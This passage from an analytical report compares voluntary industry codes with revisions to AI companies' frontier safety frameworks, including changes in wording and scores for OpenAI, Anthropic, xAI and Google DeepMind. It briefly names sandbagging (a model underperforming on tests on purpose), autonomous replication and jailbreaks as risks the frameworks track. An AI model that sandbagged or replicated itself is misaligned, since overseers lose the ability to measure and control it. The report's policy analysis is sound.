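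The text was detailed, with ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it included little about results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

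*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of an industry programme with non-members to test whether self-regulation could work without sanctions. The findings favoured sceptics, who expected firms to adopt the programme on paper and avoid the effort. Optimists had thought that embarrassment in front of other chief executives, shared norms and the exchange of good practice would be enough. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong informal pressure, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

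All the members had the same text, so this comparison cannot show what effect a more precise text would have had. It is better evidence about checking and sanctions. It also shows that length is a poor guide to precision, since the text listed a hundred practices but let each company set its own targets. An AI framework has the same gap if it prescribes committees, reviews and reports in detail but specifies no result that would stop a release.

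The comparison also depends on which firms joined. If careless firms join for the label, as club theory predicts when nobody checks compliance, members may perform badly even when the programme does no harm. King and Lenox therefore also studied which firms took part. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this kind of adverse selection among the main challenges for self-regulation, along with shirking by members and free riding.

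Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which his work with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. King and Lenox made their comparison before these changes, so it cannot show whether firms left because of them.

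### Texts that nobody proposed

All of these studies have a selection problem. Drafters usually have a good idea of what members will accept and word the texts accordingly, so researchers see only the texts that survived this process.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose drafters are preparing six separate commitments for the same twelve companies, all of which would sign any commitment that was vaguely worded. With precise wording, three of the commitments would lose one company each and the other three would lose eight each, depending on their subject.

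Suppose drafters consult twelve companies about six commitments and learn that precise wording would lose one signatory on each of the first three and an average of eight on each of the others. They make only the first three precise. A researcher who compares the published texts will find eleven signatories on each precise commitment and twelve on each vague one, and may conclude that precision loses one signatory in twelve. If the drafters had made all six precise, the average loss would have been four and a half signatories per commitment. The researcher's count is correct, but it leaves out the larger losses because the drafters never published the precise versions that would have caused them.

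Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries, because negotiators may have settled for what most could accept. They give two reasons to think the bias is not serious. Ratification varies a great deal between treaties, which would be odd if negotiators had already satisfied everyone, and the main results are similar for rich and poor countries and for democracies and autocracies. The first reason shows only that negotiators predict imperfectly what countries will accept. The second makes it less likely that powerful countries wrote the treaties to suit themselves, but negotiators could still have avoided wording that every group disliked.

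Selection can also make precision look more harmful to adoption than it is. Drafters may use exact terms mainly where members have strong incentives to cheat, as Koremenos found with punishment provisions, and such agreements might struggle to attract members however they were worded. Selection affects trade association codes too. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed American associations' environmental codes, observes that they appeared only in industries that the public and government saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Firms in those industries may accept requirements that others would refuse.

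Economists often deal with selection by finding an outside influence that changed the wording but had no other effect on membership. Bernauer and colleagues would have needed eight such influences, one for each design feature, and thought finding them impossible. A study of one feature would need only one, so it is more feasible. For example, if a court or legislature unexpectedly forced an existing programme to define a term, researchers could compare members affected by the definition with members who already met it, before and after the change.

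Successive drafts are also useful because they record wording that somebody proposed and later withdrew, but they omit wording that drafters were afraid to propose. An experiment could partly fill this gap by showing company officials randomly chosen versions of a commitment and asking which they would sign, although saying yes in a survey has no consequences for a company.

### From 211 treaties to a dozen developers

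Even a sound estimate from treaties might not apply to AI companies, partly because there are so few such companies. Suppose a vague framework and a precise one have twelve signatories each, and the vague one loses one while the precise one loses four. If the five departures had fallen at random among the twenty-four signatories, a gap at least that large would still appear nearly a third of the time. Records of individual decisions and the reasons for them will usually be more informative than a regression.

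With so few companies, each one's decision also affects the others. One country joining or leaving makes little difference to most global treaties, but if a leading developer left a framework, its competitors might follow within weeks. A small group also has an advantage. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in small groups one or two members may value the common good enough to contribute more than their share. They think Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it was better off joining Responsible Care whatever other firms did. A large AI developer might make the same calculation, unless it expected to lose more from a cautious release schedule than from a damaged reputation.

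## Four voluntary codes outside AI that were tightened

In four fields outside AI (private security guards, bank lending to fossil fuel companies, online disinformation and money laundering), drafters made a voluntary text more demanding after many parties had accepted an easier version. Several things changed at once in every case, so none isolates the effect of precision. The cases still give a fairly good idea of what reluctant members object to and what keeps them in.

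### Private security

In the 2000s, private guards in Iraq killed unarmed civilians, most notoriously in Baghdad's Nisoor Square, and it was often unclear who could hold their employers to account. The Swiss government brought security companies, governments and human rights groups together to write the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which opened for signature in November 2010. Signatories promised to vet and train their guards, to limit the use of force largely to defending themselves and others, and to hold subcontractors to the same rules.

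Anne-Marie Buzatu's *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* recounts that a company could sign just by sending the Swiss government a letter describing its business and affirming that it would follow the code. It paid no fee, and nobody made a substantial check. Buzatu ran the drafting process as a neutral facilitator, so she knows it from the inside but has some stake in its success. The first 58 companies signed on 10 November 2010, according to IHRB, an institute that works on business and human rights. *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013) reports that 708 had signed by September 2013. Participants of every kind complained that companies were getting a sort of licence without proving anything. Some signatories allegedly provided no security, only related services such as training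 and consulting.

The drafters had deliberately left oversight vague because they had not yet agreed how it should work. In September 2013 they launched an association, ICoCA, to provide it. Member companies had to get their policies and management systems certified, accept monitoring (including field visits) and answer complaints. The association could expel them. Members paid $1,000 to join and first-year dues of $2,500 to $9,000, depending on revenue.

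Membership requirements had become much stricter, and outsiders had gained authority, but the promises about force and vetting stayed the same. The association's charter even became less detailed. After more than 800 comments from nearly 40 organisations, the steering committee cut the 26-page first draft to 11 pages and left the procedures for certification, monitoring and complaints for later. It could do this because the participants had already agreed on who would make the decisions. The board has twelve seats, divided equally between companies, governments and civil society, and a decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group. Companies can therefore block a procedure if three of their four representatives oppose it, but they need votes from both other groups to adopt one.

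The association opened with 135 industry members, according to GardaWorld, a member itself. That is about one in five of the 708 signatories, or a little under one in four if the total was "nearly 600", as *ICoCA Launch Marks Significant Step to Improve Private Security Contractor Oversight*, by Human Rights First, reports. Either way, most companies that had accepted the code when it required only a letter did not immediately accept it once it also required fees and inspections.

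Adoption did fall, though perhaps by less than the figures suggest. The companies that stayed out had declined to join a new body, not withdrawn from one, and some had never been security providers. More importantly, nobody knew how many of the 708 signatories were following the code, so it is unclear how much good behaviour was lost with the signatures.

The association's membership shrank further before it grew, according to its own counts in ICoCA (2017), ICoCA (2025) for the end of 2024, and its latest annual report (ICoCA, 2025).

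| Date | Companies | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013, code | 708 signatories | None |
| September 2013, association | 135 members | None yet |
| October 2017 | 101 members | 9 |
| December 2024 | 158 members and affiliates | 66 (January 2025) |
| November 2025 | 177 members and affiliates | 85 |

The last two rows include affiliates, who are neither certified nor on the two-year path to certification. Excluding the 70 affiliates, the association had 107 company members in November 2025, hardly more than the 101 it had eight years earlier. Over the same period, the number that had passed an outside check rose from 9 to 85.

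The association reached that point partly by giving companies more time. Under its original rules, companies without a certificate would have lost their membership at the end of September 2018. In October 2017, 92 of the 101 member companies still had no certificate, and members amended the rules that year. ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process* (2020) sets out the new arrangement, which gave existing members until April 2020 to get certified and new members two years from joining. Until then they kept their votes but had to meet interim benchmarks. The amendment postponed the requirement without weakening it, and companies that missed the new deadline would still lose their membership.

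There may also have been too few certifiers. When Buzatu was writing, only two organisations, both in the UK, offered certification to the main American standard for security companies. ICoCA (2025) counted 15 approved certifiers in its June board minutes, up from 8 in 2023. An AI code that requires an outside laboratory to test every model could likewise be held up by a shortage of laboratories.

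Companies had a commercial reason to accept all this, because important customers wanted it. UN guidelines from 2012 made membership of the association a condition for hiring armed guards. The Australian foreign ministry required bidders in conflict zones to have signed the code or be willing to, the US State Department planned to require membership, and a Swiss law required it of companies operating from Switzerland in most foreign countries. Buzatu noticed that companies in the same region signed up in clusters when the UN invited bids there. The timing connects joining with a particular contract, which is unusually direct evidence for the club theory of membership. The benefit has limits, though. The US Department of Defense asked for conformance with the American standard instead of membership, and at the June 2025 meeting ICoCA's board was still worried about clients who choose guards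 only on price.

### Climate finance

Race to Zero is a UN-backed campaign whose members pledge to bring their greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. In June 2022 it had 5,235 businesses and 441 large investors, along with cities, regions and universities, according to IET's *UN climate plan sets tough standards for members to eradicate fossil fuels*. Many banks took part through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. The alliance belonged to a larger coalition, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), which required its members to meet the campaign's criteria.

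The criteria for the UN's Race to Zero campaign already called for halving emissions by 2030 but did not mention fossil fuels, according to *UN’s Race to Zero Campaign throws down the gauntlet to GFANZ* by BankTrack, a group that campaigns against bank lending to polluting industries. In June 2022 Race to Zero added a pledge to phase "down and out" all unabated fossil fuels, meaning those burned without capturing the emissions. An interpretation guide said members must restrict the development and financing of new fossil fuel assets, and that "this includes no new coal projects".

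The old text specified an exact result but let banks choose how to reach it. A bank with a target for 2030 could therefore finance a coal mine in 2022 and plan to make up for it later. The guide ruled this out, so it restricted loans that a bank might want to make right away.

It was also much stricter for most of the industry. Capital Monitor looked at the coal policies of 249 large banks, asset owners and asset managers in GFANZ and found that 160 had some restriction on coal, but only 62 had any that applied to companies developing new coal plants, mines or infrastructure. Three quarters would therefore have needed a new policy, and some of the others probably a tougher one. The campaign gave existing members a year, until 15 June 2023, to comply or "risk being removed", according to campaign leaders quoted by BankTrack.

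*U.N. campaign toughens standards for company net-zero plans* (Jessop and Wilkes, 2022) reported that the new criteria followed a consultation among more than 200 independent experts. The banks' own bodies soon questioned whether they had to follow the criteria. BankTrack's *NZBA implementation of the new criteria of the UN Race to Zero* quotes a press report that the UN's finance initiative thought individual alliances were unlikely to need to update their core commitments. BankTrack hoped the report was wrong, because otherwise the link between GFANZ and the campaign would be rather meaningless.

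Large US banks threatened to leave GFANZ that September, partly because they feared legal liability. The explicit rule on coal lasted less than four months. By 4 October the criteria no longer included the phrase "no new coal projects", according to a note in Linklaters' *GFANZ and UN Race to Zero announce transition plan guidance*. The pledge still recognised that reaching net zero would require phasing out unabated fossil fuels, but the interpretation guide now explained that this did not mean a single date for all organisations and sectors.

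Later that month the banking alliance's chair, Tracey McDermott, told members that Race to Zero "does not have the ability to impose requirements" on the alliance or its banks. CGFI's *Bankers Told They Can Ignore Binding Fossil-Finance Restrictions* (2022) reports her letter and a reply from the finance researcher Ben Caldecott, who pointed out that GFANZ members had to be part of Race to Zero and wondered whether GFANZ would drop that condition. GFANZ dropped it within weeks.

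Guidance can clearly narrow a commitment, since the guide made enough difference for someone to threaten to leave over it. The same document then loosened the commitment by interpreting it more generously. A guide is easier to change than a text that members have signed, which helps whoever has more influence at the time. McDermott's letter also suggests that drafters need recognised authority to interpret a commitment before their interpretation can bind anyone who dislikes it.

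It is harder to say whether the banks objected to precision or to strictness. A ban on financing new coal is both precise and strict, and a bank that made money from coal had an obvious reason to resist it. The legal worry, however, may come from the precision itself. Competition authorities may scrutinize competitors that agree to refuse business to an industry, and an explicit ban is easier to challenge than a general aim. AI companies that jointly promised not to sell a certain kind of model might face a similar problem, even if each would have made the promise alone.

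The softer wording kept most banks in the alliance for about two years. The largest US banks then left between December 2024 and January 2025, around Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and the alliance shut down in October 2025. The coal rule is unlikely to have driven them out, since it had been dropped more than two years before they left. If anything, this shows that giving up a precise commitment does not guarantee that members who belonged mostly for political reasons will stay.

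### Disinformation

Large online platforms and advertisers first agreed to the voluntary EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The European Commission asked for a stronger code, and a new version followed in 2022 with 44 commitments and 128 more detailed measures. Many required platforms to report indicators, such as how many users had seen a tool for judging information. The drafters also intended the code to become an official benchmark under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of online platforms.

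Signatories to the 2022 code did not have to accept all of it. Each filed a document listing the measures it subscribed to, and some measures were relevant only to fact-checkers or advertisers. Twitter withdrew completely in May 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. The other large platforms stayed, and the code had 42 signatories in February 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

The platforms' subscriptions tell a different story. In January 2025, as the code was about to acquire its legal role, the Commission published new subscription documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared these with the 2022 versions for eleven services. It treated four commitments without separate measures as measures, which made 132 in total. Adding up its figures for each company gives the following:

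| Company (services) | Subscriptions in 2022 | Subscriptions in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (3) | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok (1) | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google (3) | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta (4) | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All (11) | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The average service subscribed to about 77 measures in 2022 and 53 in 2025. All four companies were signatories both times.

Democracy Reporting International is a signatory and is critical of the platforms, but its figures come from the companies' own documents. The figures describe what platforms promised, which may differ from what they do. A platform could drop a measure and continue the activity, as TikTok said it would try to do with its data on political advertising. Earlier studies that the organisation cites also found that platforms only partly complied with measures they had accepted.

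The cuts were uneven. Subscriptions fell by 64 per cent for measures that support fact-checkers, 55 per cent for political advertising and 52 per cent for helping researchers, but by only 12 per cent for the website that publishes reports and 5 per cent for the permanent task force. Platforms kept most of the administrative measures and dropped those that required them to work with outsiders on contentious subjects. The administrative measures are not obviously vaguer than the others, so the cuts do not look like an attempt to get rid of precise wording.

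The wording was essentially the same as in 2022, but subscribing now had different consequences. Independent auditors would check the commitments every year, and a platform with a negative finding would have a month to respond to the auditors' recommendations. The European Commission could also use the code to judge whether a platform was meeting its duties under the act. A platform that declined a measure could be asked to show that its own alternative worked equally well. Even a platform that accepted every measure was not guaranteed to be found compliant, because an EU official told Euronews that signing did not "presume innocence".

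LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation. This complaint is almost the opposite of the usual worry about precision. When an auditor has to decide whether a company kept a vague promise, the vagueness is a risk for the company, and clearer wording might make it more willing to sign.

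Democracy Reporting International is unconvinced by LinkedIn's complaint, because the indicators attached to each commitment made the code easier to audit than the law. It also found LinkedIn's explanation for dropping the fact-checking measures inconsistent. The company called them out of proportion to its risks, although its own assessment rated the risk of election misinformation as high. The complaint may therefore have been partly a pretext, but the problem it described still seems real. Drafters who plan to add audits to a loosely worded code should probably tighten its definitions first.

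The 31 per cent fall has other possible explanations besides the audits. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they no longer needed the political advertising measures because they did not allow such advertisements, and Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop accepting them in the EU. The documents also appeared two days after the inauguration of a US administration that was expected to oppose European regulation of American platforms. Meta had just announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, although it kept nearly all the European measures for the time being. The fall is therefore the combined effect of law, business decisions and politics, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

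The companies also took each other's decisions into account. TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments on the condition that similar services did the same, and all the companies dropped a commitment to fund an independent body that would vet researchers. When a promise costs money or attracts criticism, a company may keep it only as long as its rivals do.

The code became auditable on 1 July 2025 at the signatories' request, according to its Transparency Centre. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports* records that the four companies have since published reports under it. After removing much of what they disliked, the companies stayed in a code that had become more consequential.

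### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides the most encouraging example of a tightened voluntary text, but also the one least like an AI code. The G7 created it in 1989 to work out how countries should fight money laundering, and it issued 40 Recommendations a year later. These are an international standard, not a treaty, and countries are supposed to implement them through measures that suit their own legal systems.

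FATF issued new versions of its recommendations in 1996, 2003 and 2012. After the attacks of September 2001, it added eight special recommendations on terrorist financing, and later a ninth, according to its *20 years*. The latest amendments date from June 2026.

Much of the text's precision comes from its interpretive notes. The 1996 version already had them, and FATF (2012) counts them as part of the standard, together with the Recommendations and a glossary. A recommendation might tell banks to identify their customers, while the note would explain what this means when the customer is a company with several owners. Race to Zero's guide had much the same function, but the banks could deny that its drafters had any authority over them. FATF's members adopt the notes themselves and assess one another's laws against the standard.

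FATF began with 16 members, according to Financial Wiki's *Financial Action Task Force*, and had 26 when its *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996) appeared. It now has 39. Over the same period, the Recommendations became longer, more detailed and stricter as they came to cover terrorist financing and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

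This doesn't show that countries like precise rules, because refusing to join FATF gives a country little protection from its standard. FATF publicly lists countries with weak controls, whether or not they are members, on a "grey list" for those with serious gaps and a "black list" for the worst. Banks elsewhere may then avoid customers from those countries or treat them with suspicion. Regional bodies modeled on FATF, such as ESAAMLG in eastern and southern Africa, also promote the Recommendations among non-members. Joining does give a country a say in the next revision.

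Growth in membership is also a poor measure of what countries do, because a country could pass a law that matches every recommendation and never prosecute anybody. FATF tries to detect this through peer review, which its own history describes as the main source of further pressure to adopt the rules. The early members also wrote the standard before the others joined, which resembles the sequential construction strategy that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described for international organisations.

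### Why adoption held in some codes and fell in others

The four codes' histories differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most, but they can rule out some simple explanations.

| Code | What became stricter | Who wrote the change | What leaving or staying out cost | Political change | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private security, 2013 | Fees, certification, monitoring | Companies, governments and civil society, with equal votes | Access to some contracts | None obvious | Fell to about a fifth, then slowly recovered; certification rose |
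| Race to Zero, 2022 | Limits on new fossil fuel finance | A campaign, after consulting experts | Mostly criticism | Change of US administration, two years later | Wording withdrawn; banking alliance closed in 2025 |
| Disinformation, 2025 | Audits and a link to law, with much the same wording | EU institutions, at the end of a process the platforms had joined | Having to justify other measures to the regulator | Change of US administration, same month | Four large platforms stayed with 31% fewer subscriptions |
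| Money laundering, from 1990 | Wider scope and more detailed duties | Member governments | Possible public listing | Attacks of September 2001 | Membership grew from 16 to 39 |

All four codes became stricter in some way, so exact wording alone can't explain the losses. The wording of the disinformation code barely changed, yet platforms still dropped almost a third of their subscriptions, an effect that researchers comparing only the texts would not have predicted.

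The consequences of staying out fit the pattern better. A security company outside the association could lose a UN contract, and a country that ignored FATF could be put on a list. A bank that left the climate alliance could expect some bad publicity, but by early 2025 American banks may have seen a greater political risk in staying. The disinformation code lies in between. Leaving it altogether would have attracted the regulator's attention, but the platforms could drop individual measures fairly easily, and they did.

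Drafters therefore have to decide whether members may choose among the commitments. Suppose ten companies consider a code with ten commitments. If they must accept all ten, four sign, making 40 promises in total. If they may choose, all ten sign and accept five each, making 50. The second code has more members and more promises, but if every company leaves out the same expensive audit, it may achieve less than the first. The security association took something like the first approach, although it gave companies time to comply. It had few members, but a growing share of them had certificates. The disinformation code let members choose and kept almost all of them, but it completely lost the commitment to an independent body for vetting researchers.

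Participation in the drafting probably helps, though the evidence is weaker. Security companies had asked for regulation and had enough votes to block rules they found intolerable. Banks, by contrast, faced a rule from a campaign whose authority they did not accept. But the platforms helped design the disinformation code and still withdrew from much of it three years later, so a company that helped write a commitment will not necessarily stick to it when circumstances change.

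The time members had to adapt may also have mattered. FATF left six to nine years between its main revisions, and the security association extended its own deadline when most members looked likely to miss it. Race to Zero gave banks one year to stop financing a whole class of projects. A longer transition might have saved the coal rule, or only given the banks more time to lobby against it.

The effect of politics is the hardest to separate from other influences, because the sharpest losses in climate finance and disinformation came within weeks of the same change of government in Washington. The security association's company membership rose through that change, from 158 in December 2024 to 177 in November 2025, and the United States remained one of its eight member governments. The comparison is rough, because private security was less contentious than climate or free speech and many of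 the association's members were based outside the United States, including in Iraq. But those members also had customers who required membership regardless of who was president.

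## How AI companies' own safety frameworks have changed from version to version

An AI company can revise its own safety framework without any other signatory's agreement, so its revisions are fairly direct evidence of which commitments it is willing to keep. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have all revised theirs. Some of the new wording is more precise, especially about capability thresholds and reports, but each company has also given itself more discretion in at least one area where the earlier text would have constrained it.

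### How much the frameworks promise

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

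A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. It scored 0 if its framework did not mention a practice, and 50 if the framework described a structured approach with important gaps. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent on external audit for promising annual audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic scored 75 because its roughly annual review covered only procedures. Google DeepMind scored 10 because it mentioned outside expertise only as a possibility.

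Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. To estimate what was achievable, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores any company received on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those scores would get 54 per cent, three times the median.

The scores look low partly because companies are measured against practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades, a standard Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They also scored only the published frameworks, so a company can score badly because it writes little about its careful practices, or score well on a promise it breaks. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains them. The researchers also didn't assess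 whether a practice was well designed, so a company could get credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose SaferAI's role and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

The scores also combine precision with obligation and with how many subjects a framework covers, so they don't measure precision alone. A company could raise its score by adding a vague paragraph on a risk it had ignored, or by changing "may" to "will" without otherwise making the sentence more exact.

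The 54 per cent is probably somewhat too high an estimate of what one company could do. It uses the best of twelve scores on every criterion, so any score that was too generous can push it up. Some of the best practices may also have been easy to promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as frontier developers. They suggest that such companies may face less pressure to implement their frameworks. A company whose models are years from a threshold can promise exact safeguards while changing almost nothing it does, so its promise has little of what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called depth.

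### Practices not yet adopted or not yet invented

The gap between typical and best practice varies a good deal between the four groups of criteria.

| Group | Median | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

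Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies may mainly need to adopt governance practices that already exist in other industries. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. Yet of the twelve AI companies assessed, only G42 had a formal management committee for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

Improving risk analysis may depend more on innovation, because some of the methods may not exist yet. None of the companies stated how likely a severe harm would have to be to become unacceptable, or set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

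If this is right, outside pressure could make governance commitments more precise fairly quickly, but in risk analysis it might only produce arbitrary numbers. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a company is unable to give a number or unwilling to. A company can measure how often its own testers break through a filter, but it may prefer not to publish a figure it could later miss. OpenAI has defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it has not said what probability of such harm it would accept. That omission could come from caution about liability as easily as from immature science.

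The companies also describe security, which protects a model from theft, more precisely than the safeguards that stop customers from misusing it. Amazon scored highest on security, at 74 per cent. It spent nearly three pages on its infrastructure and named specific encryption standards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI shared the highest score for deployment safeguards, which was only 40 per cent. Stelling and colleagues think the gap may exist because security teams can borrow established protocols from cybersecurity, while deployment safety has no equivalent.

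Established security standards explain the leaders' scores better than those of the other companies. xAI and Naver scored zero on security and Meta scored 10 per cent, although the same protocols were available to them. Every company scored at least 10 per cent on deployment safeguards. Established standards make precise commitments easier to write, but companies must also be willing to make them.

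### Looser wording at xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues compared the wording and lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version | Main change |
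|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | Outside red teams would test safeguards | xAI "may" show vetted red teams unredacted publications | Commitment dropped |
| xAI, law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "May notify" | Lower obligation |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" | Lower precision |
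| Google DeepMind, weapons | Named scientific protocols and self-replicating agents | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Lower precision |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition | Lower precision |
| Google DeepMind, monitoring after release | Listed the evidence to use, such as misuse incidents | "Post-market monitoring" | Lower precision |
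| Google DeepMind, safety cases | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Lower obligation |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Lower precision |
| Google DeepMind, competitors | No provision | May consider added risk relative to competitors | Lower strictness |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If Google DeepMind left a safety case unchanged after new tests, an outsider could have criticised the company under the earlier wording, but under the later wording it could reply that it had not deemed an update necessary.

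The new baseline for AI research could rise as progress speeds up, making the threshold harder to reach. Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, so that a doubling meant 20 points a year. If progress then sped up to 15 points a year, the company could count those faster years as part of its "historical rates". A doubling would then mean 30 points a year, and progress of 25 points a year would no longer reach the threshold. The original wording wasn't fully exact either, since it gave the doubling only as an example, but its dates fixed the baseline.

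xAI's timing invites suspicion. The February draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version in August left them out. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had crossed them, since a company may also drop a threshold after learning that it was badly chosen. But xAI did not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

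Stelling and colleagues also caution that Google DeepMind's internal practice may have stayed the same or improved while its public wording became vaguer. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk areas they looked for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, which would make it easier to tell whether a company revised its framework because it learned something or because it was backing away from a commitment. Companies now have another reason to use noncommittal words such as "may", because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

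### What OpenAI sharpened and removed

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, made its main revision so far in April 2025, and began rewriting it again in 2026. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company reduced its capability levels to two. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical model.

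This connects each level to a definite consequence. OpenAI also added a Safeguards Report, which describes how it designed its protections and checked that they work. At least one threshold, the one for AI self-improvement, is unusually exact. According to the text Stelling and colleagues quote, a model meets it if it makes possible an improvement equivalent to a new generation of models, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time OpenAI needed in 2024, and if this pace lasts for several months.

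OpenAI's key requirement, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, still depends on judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group gives its opinion on whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI also narrowed what the framework covers. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The three areas that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. It placed five other risks, including sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance on tests) and autonomous replication, in a new research category while it worked on ways to evaluate them.

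The requirement that a risk be measurable makes the framework more precise, partly by excluding risks that OpenAI cannot yet measure. A reader who looked only at the tracked categories could miss that the clearer rules covered less. According to Stelling and colleagues, the first version had also included a workstream dedicated to finding new kinds of risk. OpenAI had conceded in that version that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". None of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored above 10 per cent on looking for unknown risks.

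The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce that it is making an adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. This exception is fairly precise, but it weakens the requirements it applies to.

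Such exceptions could lead companies to weaken their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose three companies measure the strength of their safeguards on the same scale and all start at 10. If one drops to 4, the second could drop to 5 and still be more protective, and the third could then compare itself with either of them. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Stelling and colleagues report a contrasting argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a company with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

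### Anthropic's first two versions

Anthropic's policy has the fullest public history. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog that goes back to the first.

The first version of Anthropic's framework contained many numerical requirements. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and leave a sixfold buffer, so that it would detect dangerous capabilities well before a model reached them. The framework also specified how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

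A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found four shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy, had left some basic techniques out of its testing, and had not designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these had created more than minimal risk. It also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

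In version 2.0 of its framework, released in October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the buffer with an informal estimate of how its models would improve. It also stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that the short interval had forced its teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly, and that its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one.

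These are sensible reasons. Diver's distinction between a rule that is easy to apply and a rule that serves its purpose fits the three-month deadline quite well. But an outsider could have checked the old deadline with a calendar, while only an expert with access to the company's evidence can check the new argument. The exact rules had made small failures visible, and Anthropic responded mostly by making the rules less exact. It did make some parts more specific, for example by adding a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research.

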